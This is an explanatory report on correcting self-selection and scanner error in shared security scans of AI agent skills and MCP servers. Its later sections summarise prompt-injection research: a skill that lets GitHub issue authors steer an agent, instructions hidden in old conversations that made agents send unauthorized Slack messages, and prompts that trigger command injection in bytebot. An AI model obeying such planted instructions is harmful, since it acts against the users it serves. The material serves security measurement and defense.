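The German vaccination surveys show a real reversal of this kind. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 surveys of adults under 60 with official figures. Seven of the eight that began between February and June 2021 underestimated the vaccination rate, while at least 23 of the 26 later ones overestimated it. A trend line through all 34 would have overstated how fast vaccination was rising. The study covers errors of every kind, so the reversal may not have come from selection.

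A small change in selection could explain the rise in agentic adoption among Snyk's customers from 28.4% to 33%. The odds of adoption rose by about 24%, so if true adoption had stayed constant, adopters would only need to have become about 24% more likely to be in the data, relative to non-adopters. A change of that size is quite possible, since the sample grew about sixfold between the two editions.

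Snyk also reported that the share of organisations with "full-stack agentic architecture" had nearly doubled since January. Selection alone could explain this only if these organisations' relative chance of being in the data had also roughly doubled. That is harder to believe, so the second claim is the safer of the two, as long as Snyk defined and detected such systems the same way both times.

### Comparisons between groups

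Self-selection biases a comparison of how common flawed components are among users of two coding agents when the sharing ratio, between affected and unaffected users, differs between the products. If the ratio is the same for both, the comparison holds even when users of one product share ten times as often overall. Suppose 10% of each product's users are affected, but the maker of one product emails customers whose agents have misbehaved and suggests a scan. If affected users of that product then share twice as often as its other users, the data will show 18.2% for it and 10% for its competitor.

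*The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) gives conditions under which one can tell the direction of the error in such a comparison, even if not the size. The comparison uses the odds ratio, which is the odds of having the condition in one group divided by the odds in a second. If belonging to the first group and having the condition both make people more likely to be in the data, and their combined effect is no greater than the sum of their separate effects, the observed odds ratio is too low.

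Suppose 1% of unaffected light users of agents share their scans. Being a heavy user adds one percentage point to that rate, and so does being affected, so 3% of affected heavy users share theirs. If 10% of heavy users and 5% of light users are truly affected, the rates in the shared data will be 14.3% and 9.5%. Both are too high, but the odds ratio has dropped from 2.1 to 1.6. An analyst with good reason to believe these assumptions could conclude that the real difference is at least as large as the observed one. The assumptions fail if being affected raises the sharing rate much more among heavy users, perhaps because only they know about scanners.

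Rankings are more reliable when the real differences are large. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of US states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. By May the correlation had reached 0.78, according to Bradley and colleagues, even though the survey's overestimate of the national rate had grown. Reinhart and Tibshirani attribute the improvement to the states' vaccination rates, which were similar in March and then diverged. Volunteer scans might likewise identify a component with ten times the usual rate of findings but be useless for ranking twenty components whose rates are nearly equal.

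Researchers who run large volunteer studies often make this distinction. *Mental health in UK Biobank*, which covers 157,366 people who completed an online questionnaire, advises against using the results to estimate prevalence but supports using them to study how risk factors relate to disorders. However, the data could hide a relationship that depends on unskilled work, because unskilled workers' share of the respondents was only about a fifth of their share of the population. Similarly, a dataset with hardly any office workers could miss a flaw that mostly affects the agents they use.

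## Can weights, bounds or follow-up repair a self-selected sample?

If a dataset has too few office workers, the obvious repair is to give each one more weight, as pollsters routinely do. This works if they know the make-up of the population and if the office workers in the data resemble those outside it.

### Weighting

Post-stratification averages the rates in different groups using their shares of the population instead of their shares of the sample. In an invented example, 1,000 agent users share their scans. Of the 800 who work in enterprises, 5% are affected, and of the 200 hobbyists, 20% are affected, so the rate in the sample is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. But if enterprise users are only 40% of the population and hobbyists are 60%, a better estimate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%.

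Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer by counting each volunteer as the number of people they stand for. In a population of 100,000, 1 in 50 enterprise users and 1 in 300 hobbyists shared. The 40 affected enterprise users therefore stand for 2,000 people and the 40 affected hobbyists for 12,000, which again gives 14%. The advantage of this method is that an analyst can estimate the probability of sharing from many characteristics at once, usually by comparing the volunteers with a random reference sample. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) combines such a model of who takes part with a model of the outcome, so that in large samples the estimate is right if either model is correct.

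Weighting reduces precision. These 1,000 reports give about as much precision as 500 equally weighted ones, by a standard approximation that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights.

Weighting is also difficult when groups are small. Five characteristics with four levels each produce 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 reports would leave many of them empty. Multilevel regression with post-stratification fits a model that uses data from similar groups to help estimate the sparse ones, then averages the model's predictions, weighted by population counts. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) cites a finding that the choice of variables matters more than the choice of model, and warns that good variables are hard to get where the census is limited.

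All three methods assume that, within each group, sharing is unrelated to being affected. If affected users in both groups instead share twice as often as unaffected ones, dividing each group's odds by two, as in the previous section, gives true rates of 2.6% for enterprise users, 11.1% for hobbyists and 7.7% overall. In that case, the raw 8% was nearly right by luck, and weighting made the estimate worse by almost doubling it.

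Weighting can also increase the error in real data. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) studied a survey about the first Covid lockdown for which Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults. About 47% of those invited online took part, and official records supplied the true employment and earnings of everyone invited, including those who didn't respond. In the group offered the largest reward, the survey overestimated job losses by 2.1 percentage points. Weighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status raised the error to 4.6 points.

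Weighting often improves estimates only slightly, and it can make them worse. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) compared estimates from opt-in polls by the Pew Research Center with known benchmarks. In one poll, the average error was 8.7 points with Pew's ordinary weights and 9.1 with inverse-probability weights. For people aged 18 to 29, the average error was 13.2 points, compared with 2.9 in a probability sample.

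Weighting also requires known population shares, which are hard to get for agents. Pollsters use census counts by age, sex and education, but those traits are probably only weakly related to how many MCP servers somebody runs. The number of installed components, the agent product, the size of the employer and whether the employer manages the machine would be more useful. Snyk's telemetry covers some of these, but only for developers already in the sample, so it can't supply the population shares. The maker of a coding agent could presumably count its own users by product version and account type, which would allow weighting for that one product. For agents in general, even the total number is hard to establish. Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the data altogether, because there is nobody in that group to count more heavily.

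### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski is known for a more cautious approach, which starts without any assumption about the people who did not share. Suppose 1% of users share and 8% of those are affected. Among the other 99%, the affected share must lie somewhere between 0% and 100%. Overall prevalence is therefore at least

0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.08%

and at most

0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 100% = 99.08%.

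The range is as wide as the share of users who are missing, here 99 percentage points, whatever the scans find. Narrowing it to ten points would require scans from 90% of users. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried such bounds on survey data in 1953 but abandoned them as too conservative, and Manski later applied the idea to causal inference and many economic models.

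The range becomes useful only with an added assumption. Manski and Molinari (2020) faced the same problem in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, when Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its residents by April 2020. They assumed that untested people were no more likely than tested people to have had the virus, which was reasonable because getting a test usually required symptoms or contact with a known case. This assumption narrowed the range for Illinois to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

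The corresponding assumption for agents, that users who share are affected at least as often as the rest, would narrow the range to between 0.08% and 8%. But users who share could instead be affected less often, which would make the range 8% to 99.08%. Guessing the direction of the bias from the data is risky. Dutz and colleagues chose the direction that their survey responses suggested, and the resulting ranges did not contain the true value for any of the six outcomes they checked.

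A limit on the sharing ratio allows for selection in either direction. These ranges again start from 1% of users sharing and 8% of those who share being affected.

| Assumed limits on the sharing ratio | Range for the true share |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.08% to 99.08% |
| One tenth to 10 | 0.9% to 46.5% |
| One fifth to 5 | 1.7% to 30.3% |
| One half to 2 | 4.2% to 14.8% |
| Two thirds to 1.5 | 5.5% to 11.5% |

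Stoye (2020) derives bounds of this kind in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, using the ratio of infected people's odds of getting tested to other people's odds. This is almost the same as the ratio of testing rates when few people get tested. For Italy on 24 April 2020, the upper bound on infections was 16.9% if infected people were at least as likely as others to get tested. It fell to 9.4% if their odds were at least twice as high, and to 5.1% if they were at least five times as high.

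The bounds narrow only because of the assumed limit, so they are only as credible as the reason for choosing it. Given the antibody studies in the previous section, "one half to 2" is a reasonable range to show for agents, but the true value could fall outside it.

### What a sensitivity analysis should report

A sensitivity analysis shows how a result changes as an assumption changes. For shared scans, it should give the number of users observed, the best estimate of the population size, and the result for several sharing ratios, and explain why each ratio is plausible. It should also give the ratio at which the main claim fails. If an analyst claims that at least 5% of users are affected, and 8% of the observed users are, the claim holds unless affected users share more than 1.65 times as often as the rest.

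Random error reduces that margin. With 1,000 reports, the 95% interval around 8% runs from about 6.3% to 9.7%. At 6.3%, a ratio of only 1.3 would be enough to overturn the claim.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend this double calculation for a related measure, the E-value. Of 87 articles in a review they discuss, 33 reported the E-value only for the main estimate, which makes a result look more robust than it is. VanderWeele and Mathur also want researchers to name the factors they suspect and compare them with measured associations. For agent scans, these factors could include a recent failure, the number of installed servers and a security team's instructions. They suspect that some researchers report a sensitivity analysis only when the result is favorable, so an analyst should choose the range of ratios before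 seeing the result.

An assumption can also fix part of the answer in advance. Manski and Molinari allowed up to 40% of negative Covid tests to be wrong. Stoye points out that their upper bound could then never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. Stoye instead assumed that the test missed between 5% and 30% of infected people, and got an upper bound of 27.9% for Illinois on 6 April, compared with Manski and Molinari's 51.7%. Running the analysis on imaginary data with no findings is a quick check for this mistake.

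### Bounds and E-values for incident databases

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using Manski's bounds and E-values on AI incident data to estimate how much more often failures lead to harm when a system acts with less human oversight. They recognise that incident databases over-represent highly visible events. Their proposal is a short sketch without worked numbers, and they leave the empirical work to others.

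Suppose there are 100,000 highly automated agents and 100,000 closely supervised ones, and a database lists 300 incidents for the first group and 100 for the second. The recorded rates are 0.3% and 0.1%, a ratio of 3. If up to half of the incidents in each group went unreported, the true numbers are 300 to 600 and 100 to 200, so the true ratio is between 1.5 and 6. If up to 90% went unreported, the ratio is between 0.3 and 30. We can be sure that the highly automated agents have more incidents only if each group is missing less than two thirds of its incidents.

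The arithmetic is sound, but an incident database contains neither the share of incidents that went unreported nor the figure of 100,000 agents. Srivastava and Sah do list denominators among the data researchers would need. Without denominators, the two groups can't be compared, because every record in the database is an incident and the "risk" is 100% in both.

The E-value has a different problem. It measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away a difference between two groups. For a risk ratio RR, it is

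RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

which for a ratio of 3 is about 5.4. A hidden factor, such as a company's appetite for risk, would have to be associated with both automation and incidents by a factor of at least 5.4 to explain the whole difference. That sounds reassuring. But if people report incidents with highly automated agents three times as often, the difference disappears without any hidden common cause.

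A threefold gap in reporting is quite plausible. An agent that deletes a database by itself is more newsworthy than a bad suggestion that an employee approved. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Kumar and colleagues add that people seldom report the controls that worked, and state that no count in their registry estimates incidence or prevalence.

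*Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) adapts the E-value to selection bias. It uses the example of a study of Zika virus and microcephaly, a birth defect. The study missed pregnancies that ended early and found an odds ratio of 73.1. For selection alone to produce that ratio, a hidden factor would need four separate associations of about 16.6 each, which is hardly credible. For a ratio of 3, associations of 2.9 would be enough. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the method to confounding, selection and misclassification together. These methods could help compare groups of agents in a dataset that includes agents without incidents, but they don't apply to a single prevalence because it has no second group to compare with.

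### Randomised invitations and rewards

The methods so far work with the data that volunteers supplied. Someone who controls the invitations can also learn something about the people who don't take part.

Suppose the maker of a coding agent asks all its users to share a scan and offers a randomly chosen half of them $20. The two halves are alike before the offer, so if sharing is unrelated to being affected, the proportion of shared scans with findings should be the same in both, apart from chance. A clear difference means that affected and unaffected users share scans at different rates.

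The Norwegian survey included such an experiment. Statistics Norway randomly assigned people a chance, from 0% to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% among people with no chance of winning and 51.6% among those with the highest chance. Among participants, 7.5% of those with no chance of winning had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with the highest chance.

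With the reward, participants who had applied for benefits rose from 3.4% to 5.4% of everyone invited, or about 2 points, while total participation rose by 6 points. So about a third of the extra participants had applied for benefits, over four times the rate among people who took part without a reward. This calculation assumes that the reward deterred no one who would have taken part without it.

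Rewards made the survey less accurate in some respects. Responses from the best-rewarded group overestimated employment before the lockdown by nearly 11 points, compared with about 6 in the unrewarded group. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. Rewards attracted busy people with jobs, while reminders reached people with lower earnings and less work. Similarly, a payment might persuade heavy users of agents who had judged a scan not worth their time, but it would not recruit users who never opened the email.

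The test can also miss selection. If $20 attracts only people similar to those who would share without it, the two halves will have similar results, even if the users who still don't share are quite different.

### Early and late sharers

A cheaper approach is to compare people who respond at once with people who respond only after a reminder. But people who never respond may differ greatly from the late responders. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, tested this with a postal survey about the 2020 US presidential election. Among people who answered the first mailing, 87.9% had voted, compared with 81.9% of those who answered a later one. Official turnout was 66.4%, which implies that only 42.4% of the people who never answered had voted. Treating them like late responders gave an estimate of 84.2%, hardly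 better than the uncorrected 86.2%.

Li and colleagues did much better by assuming that voting changed the odds of answering by the same factor in both rounds. An invented example shows why this works. A company invites 10,000 developers to share scans, and 900 of them are affected. In each round, affected developers have twice the odds of sharing that unaffected developers have.

| Group | Developers | Affected |
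| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared at once | 2,120 | 14.2% |
| Shared after a reminder | 1,656 | 12.1% |
| Never shared | 6,224 | 6.4% |

The company sees only the first two rows and the number of developers in the third. If it assumes that the factor is the same in both rounds, it can calculate that the factor is 2. Dividing the odds among late sharers by 2 then gives the 6.4% among those who never shared, and the correct total of 9%. Treating those who never shared like late sharers would give a total of 12.5%.

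With this method and census data on age, education and other characteristics, Li and colleagues estimated turnout at 66.5%, almost exactly the official figure. But the 95% interval ran from 54.8% to 78.1%, so the close match was partly luck. The assumption also can't be tested with the survey's own data.

The assumption that late responders can stand in for people who never respond may be less plausible for agents than for voters. Whether somebody voted in November doesn't change between two letters, but a developer asked to scan may remove a suspicious server before the reminder arrives. News of an attack between the two requests could also change who responds. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) shows that even randomising how many requests each person gets isn't enough when responses depend on time. An ordinary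 opt-in scanner sends no invitations, so "late" has no clear meaning, and the date of a first scan may only show when the developer heard of the program.

### Selection models

A selection model uses one equation for whether a person shares and another for whether the person is affected, and lets the unexplained parts of the two be correlated. To estimate that correlation reliably, the analyst needs a variable that changes the chance of sharing but is otherwise unrelated to being affected. The model then uses how results change as more people share to predict the results for those who still don't. The economist James Heckman developed the classic version in the 1970s.

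*Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* (McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues, 2015) uses differences between interviewers to correct for people who refuse an HIV test. People who know or suspect that they have HIV are less likely to accept a test in a survey, so imputing their results from age or income gives a biased estimate. Some interviewers persuade more people than others, and which interviewer comes to the door is unlikely to depend on a person's HIV status. Randomly varying the reward or email text used to recruit people for agent scans could allow the same kind of correction.

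Selection models can fail when they extrapolate to people who did not respond. In a Norwegian survey, nearly all the extra people who took part because of rewards had been in work before the lockdown. A Heckman model extrapolated this pattern to most of the remaining people and put employment at 83%, when the true figure was 57%. Worst-case bounds gave a wide range, 30% to 83%, that contained the true figure. Dutz and colleagues then built a model with separate terms for declining an invitation and never seeing it, and its estimate was closer to the truth. They designed it after finding out why the simpler models had failed on these data, so success in another survey would be stronger evidence.

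The fewer people participate, the further a correction has to extrapolate. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) surveyed professors and randomised rewards and reminders, which raised completion from about 1.9% to 4.5%. It used that variation in a Heckman correction, but even in the most encouraged group, over 95% did not complete the survey. Estimates from a scanner that reaches 1% of agent users would need similarly large extrapolation.

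### What each method needs

If people have already shared their scans and there is no record of who was invited, an analyst can weight the scans by known characteristics and show a range of estimates for different sharing ratios. The other designs need a list of people to invite. With such a list, an analyst could also follow up a random sample of those who did not share, which relies much less on assumptions. Manski and Molinari likewise preferred random testing to stronger assumptions for Covid.

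| Method | What it needs | What it yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post-stratification | Each group's share of the population; no link between sharing and being affected within groups | A single estimate |
| Inverse-probability weighting | A reference sample with the same characteristics recorded; the same assumption | A single estimate |
| Multilevel regression with post-stratification | Population counts for each combination of characteristics; the same assumption; a reasonable model | Estimates for small groups and overall |
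| Worst-case bounds | The share of the population in the data | A range that is correct but usually too wide to use |
| Bounds with a limited sharing ratio | A defensible limit on the ratio | A narrower range that depends on the limit |
| Randomised rewards | A list of people to invite; a reward that changes who shares | A test for selection, and the rate among people whom the reward brings in |
| Early and late sharers | Dated requests; a condition that stays the same between them; a stable effect on sharing | An estimate for everyone invited |
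| Selection model | Something that affects sharing but not the condition; a correct model for extrapolation | An estimate for everyone invited, which can be far off |

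## How many scanner findings are real?

Scanners raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and they would do so even if every user shared a scan. The corrections for self-selection don't account for these errors and treat every finding as a real problem. Two rates describe the errors: sensitivity, the share of real cases that a scanner flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.

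### The Rogan–Gladen formula

If p is the true prevalence, then

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

The first term covers the real cases that the scanner catches, and the second covers its false alarms. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test's sensitivity was 94.1% and its specificity was 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of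 that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If a scanner flags 5% of skills and its assumed false-alarm rate is 10%, p comes out negative, so the assumed rates probably don't fit the data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem in correcting an AI model's judgments of whether recommended titles were in a catalog. For one catalog, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. A scanner with such rates flags real cases hardly more often than anything else.

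In Snyk's June data, 1 in 12 developers with an MCP server had a high or critical finding. A low rate of false alarms could produce that figure even if none of the findings were real. In a hypothetical case, the scanner would only have to wrongly flag 8.3% of developers, or about 4% of servers if each developer had two and the errors were independent.

### When real cases are rare

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best overall was skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a security review. Running on the model Qwen3.6, it flagged 93.0% of the malicious skills and 6.3% of the benign ones. Its precision, the share of its findings that were real, was 95.7%.

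That precision depends on the test set, in which 60% of the skills were malicious. With the same error rates, precision would be lower in a population with a smaller share of malicious skills.

| Skills that are malicious | Skills flagged | Findings that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (the test set) | 58% | 96% |
| 10% | 15% | 62% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 6.4% | 1.5% |

When few skills are malicious, nearly every skill the scanner checks is benign and could be falsely flagged. The flagged share is then a poor guide to the true share. Between the last two rows, the number of malicious skills falls by nine tenths, but the flagged share barely changes. Small errors in the assumed specificity also have a large effect on the corrected estimate. With a flagged share of 7.1%, the formula gives a true share of 1%. It would give 2.1% if specificity were one percentage point higher than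 assumed, and just below zero if it were one point lower.

Malicious skills seem to be rare in public collections. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills, narrowed them to 4,287 candidates with static rules, and confirmed 157 as malicious (0.16% of the total) after running candidates in a sandbox. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 (0.27% of the total). Both figures are minimums, because nobody reviewed the skills that the scanners didn't flag. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) on public skills confirmed 76 malicious skills, but its count is even less complete because the review didn't cover everything the scanner had flagged.

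Once people have checked the findings, there is a simpler way to estimate prevalence:

p = flagged share × precision / sensitivity.

For *MalSkills*, the first two factors multiply to 0.27%. The scanner's sensitivity on those 150,108 skills is unknown. If it caught half of the malicious skills, the true share would be 0.53%, and if it caught a tenth, the true share would be 2.7%.

Human verdicts are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 confirmed skills and upheld only 95 as malicious. They reclassified 34 as benign and excluded the other 28 because their intent was unclear or they were risky but not hostile.

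Many false alarms come from behavior that is suspicious in some skills but routine in others. Yang and colleagues analyzed findings behind false alarms, and 36% of those findings concerned access to credentials or local data. For example, a scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because the skill sent its access key to the ClawCall service. The service had issued that key, and the skill sends it back to log in.

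### An audit of ClawHub

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) checked scanners in use on ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. ClawHub had 65,175 listings in June 2026 and displayed results from three scanners: one built on a language model, one that used static analysis, and VirusTotal, which aggregates the results of many antivirus engines.

All three scanners gave a verdict on 61,990 listings and disagreed about 23,702 (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446. Xiong and Zhang counted both "suspicious" and "malicious" verdicts as flags, and nearly all were "suspicious". The language-model scanner rated 22,862 listings suspicious and one malicious.

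Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026) had studied such disagreement in an earlier dataset, but its labels were the registry's automated verdicts. In Xiong and Zhang's study, two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, labeled 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, then discussed the cases on which they differed. They concluded that 69 deserved a flag, meaning that the skill raised a definite concern that a person should review. This standard is much broader than malice and includes, for instance, concerns about privacy or money.

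The 180 skills came from a pool of 276 whose exact files the researchers could reproduce. Xiong and Zhang weighted each case by the number of similar cases in the pool.

| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 67.40% | 61.06% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 74.84% | 21.67% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 50.74% | 25.11% | 84.54% |

After weighting, 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had flagged deserved a flag. That is about 37 of the pool's 154 unflagged skills, and roughly a third of all the skills in the pool that deserved a flag. By the annotators' standard, it would therefore have been a serious mistake to treat a skill as safe because three scanners passed it.

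### Applying the rates to the whole registry

The language-model scanner flagged 22,863 of the roughly 64,800 listings for which it had a usable result, or 35.3%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives

(0.353 + 0.813 − 1) / (0.611 + 0.813 − 1) = 39%.

If those flags all fall among the 61,990 listings with three verdicts, the estimate is 43%. VirusTotal flagged 4,853 of about 63,300 listings, or 7.7%, which gives

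(0.077 + 0.845 − 1) / (0.251 + 0.845 − 1) = about −80%.

VirusTotal's error rates in the pool do not apply to the whole registry. In the pool, it flagged 15.5% of the skills that didn't deserve it, which is twice the share of listings it flagged in the whole registry, rightly or wrongly. Correcting the registry figure with the pool's error rates therefore gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the estimate is still negative at the upper end of the 95% interval for VirusTotal's specificity, 87.7%.

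To be sure of reviewing the right files, Xiong and Zhang included only skills whose latest version exactly matched an archive frozen on March 20, so the pool is not a random sample of ClawHub. This rule excluded more than half of the June listings, which were created after the archive, as well as older skills that had since been updated. The pool is less than half a percent of the 61,990 listings. The published rates also imply that VirusTotal flagged about 19% of the pool, compared with 7.7% of the registry.

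The 39% estimate has the same weakness, though it looks more sensible. The language-model scanner happened to flag about 35% of both the pool and the registry, so the formula returns the share of the pool that deserved a flag, which was also 39%. Even if the pool were representative, uncertainty in specificity alone would put the estimate anywhere from 31% to 46%. It would still be the share of skills that deserve human review, which is very different from the share that could harm someone.

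### Error rates change with the setting

Other tests show the same instability. Yang and colleagues found that Cisco's skill scanner flagged 12% of benign skills with its static rules, and 17% to 18% when it also used a language model. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, found that it flagged 33 of 60 benign skills (55%) by default and 40 of 60 (67%) with a language model. The two teams used different skills, models and rules for counting a flag. Yang and colleagues required a finding of high or critical severity, while Truong-Le and colleagues set a threshold for the number of alerts. A scanner's specificity therefore depends on its settings, the rule for counting a flag and the kind of skill it examines.

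The choice of language model can matter as much as the choice of scanner. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, one of the scanners on ClawHub, flagged 45.8% of the skills in Yang and colleagues' crawl of the registry as not recommended for installation. Yang and colleagues also measured its error rates with three models. Putting the 45.8% and each model's error rates into the formula gives estimates of 33%, 47% and 63% for the share of skills that are malicious.

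A scanner's verdict on the same skill can also change from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues ran Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard three times on one set of real-world skills, with the same model and settings, its verdict changed for 64.3% of them. A developer who gets a finding and scans again could therefore get a clean result without fixing anything.

Researchers who use AI models to grade other models' answers have the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with a human-labeled calibration set and reporting a confidence interval. For agent scans, the calibration set would have to come from the same population, scanner version and model as the scans it corrects.

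### Does a matching repository clear a flagged skill?

Scanners usually examine a skill in isolation, although many skills belong to larger software projects that could explain what they do. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills in March 2026 and tested whether this context explained the flagged behavior. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Agreement between scanners was again poor. Of the 8,402 Skills.sh skills flagged by at least one of five scanners, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

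The researchers then took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analyzer, built on GPT-5.3, had flagged. This gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository that contained it. They excluded skills from ClawHub, which have no linked GitHub repository, and skills at the top level of a repository. From the rest, they drew 3,000 pairs at random and copied the repositories for 2,887. An automated review compared each skill with its project's documentation and code, and 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

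The 0.52% is a share of the doubly flagged pairs that the researchers examined, not of all skills. A reader could easily confuse the two because the paper's abstract gives the figure soon after the total of 238,180 skills. A figure for all skills would have to include malicious skills that the scanners missed, and those on ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest flag rate. The result suggests that precision can be extremely low even when two scanners agree.

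How low the share of real findings is depends on whether a repository that matches a skill shows that the skill is benign. The automated review read at most 200 lines of the skill's instructions and of the project's README, plus up to three code files of 100 lines each, so it could have missed malicious content beyond those limits. An attacker can also write documentation that matches a malicious skill, as Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge. Two researchers manually inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. That is reassuring, but if 10% of such repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain none about 15% of the time.

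The same study also found seven abandoned repositories, linked from 121 skills, that an attacker could have taken over by registering the old account name. A good match is therefore fair evidence that a skill's author meant no harm, but weak evidence that the skill is safe to install. It is even weaker evidence that the skill has no accidental flaws, since well-meaning developers often write vulnerable code.

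### From a real flaw to a working attack

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) looked for accidental flaws in 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories containing skills. The scanner reported 59 findings in 43 skills, and three analysts outside the research team confirmed 53 of them. Merging confirmed findings that concerned the same operation left 41 distinct vulnerabilities. The researchers then built a working attack for each.

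None of the affected skills was malicious. One, from the Streamlit project, tells the agent to treat the details of a GitHub issue as the specification for a new feature and to "Be fully autonomous". Anyone who can write the issue can therefore influence what the agent does.

Only 2.7% of the skills had a finding, while Snyk's ToxicSkills study reported potential flaws in 36.8% of 3,984 public skills. Part of the gap may be real, because popular repositories probably get more scrutiny, but the two studies also used different scanners and standards. The analysts rated the severity of 41 of the confirmed findings as low, 11 as medium and one as high, so counting only high-severity findings would leave one across 1,587 skills.

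The scanner may also have missed flaws. The analysts searched 52 skills by hand and found nine flaws, eight of which the scanner had caught. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. The 52 skills also came from repositories where the scanner had already succeeded, so the sample probably overstates its sensitivity.

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but how often it succeeds may depend on the agent. Gandhi and colleagues found two further vulnerabilities, each of which arises only when an agent uses a particular pair of skills together. In the first, one skill retrieves old conversations and the other sends Slack messages, so instructions hidden in an old conversation can make the agent send an unauthorized message. This attack worked in 2 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 7 of 12 with GLM-5. The user had approved shell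 commands in advance in both cases. The same two skills may pose much less risk to a user whose agent asks before sending anything. None of the four skills had individual findings, so checking components one at a time would have missed both vulnerabilities.

The same approach works for MCP servers. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces how an attacker's text could reach a dangerous operation in a server's code, then tries to write a prompt that makes an agent trigger the operation. Across 39,884 server repositories, it found and demonstrated 106 new vulnerabilities. In bytebot, an agent that operates a computer, the file-writing tool inserted a file path into an administrator command without checking it, so a crafted path gave the attacker full control inside bytebot's container.

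In a comparison with two existing tools, Sun and colleagues' system had no false positives, while the others had false-positive rates of 24.6% and 43.1%. This is partly because the system reports only flaws it has exploited. Its count of 106 leaves out flaws it fails to exploit and kinds of flaw it does not look for. Dividing 106 by 39,884 would therefore give neither the share of vulnerable repositories nor an upper limit on it.

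Watching a skill run can also reduce false alarms without carrying out a full attack. Truong-Le and colleagues combined static findings with evidence from a sandbox and used a language model to assess both. Their system wrongly flagged 5 of the 60 benign skills and caught 68 of the 80 malicious ones. They caution that a run with no harmful behavior doesn't prove that a skill is benign, because the agent in the sandbox may never attempt the harmful step.

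### What a shared scan report should carry

*Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports scan results for the authors' own library of 163 skills, along with the scanner version, the language model and the date. The scan produced 988 findings, 34 of them critical, and Kassis and colleagues state that these are not a count of vulnerabilities. Of the critical findings, 28 came from three rules that flag a skill when it reads a setting from its environment and also contacts the network, as a skill does when it logs in to its own service. In an earlier scan, none of the 33 critical findings held up when checked. Kassis and colleagues have an interest in dismissing findings because they maintain the library, but anyone can compare the published results with the skills.

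For others to correct errors in shared scans, each report should include:

- the scanner's version, rules, language model and settings, and the date of the scan
- a fingerprint computed from each component's files, so that analysts can recognize copies and reviewers can examine exactly the same version
- every component found, including the clean ones and those that the scanner skipped or could not read
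- the rule and severity behind each finding
- whether anyone checked the finding, how, and with what result
- whether the user saw the result before deciding to share it.

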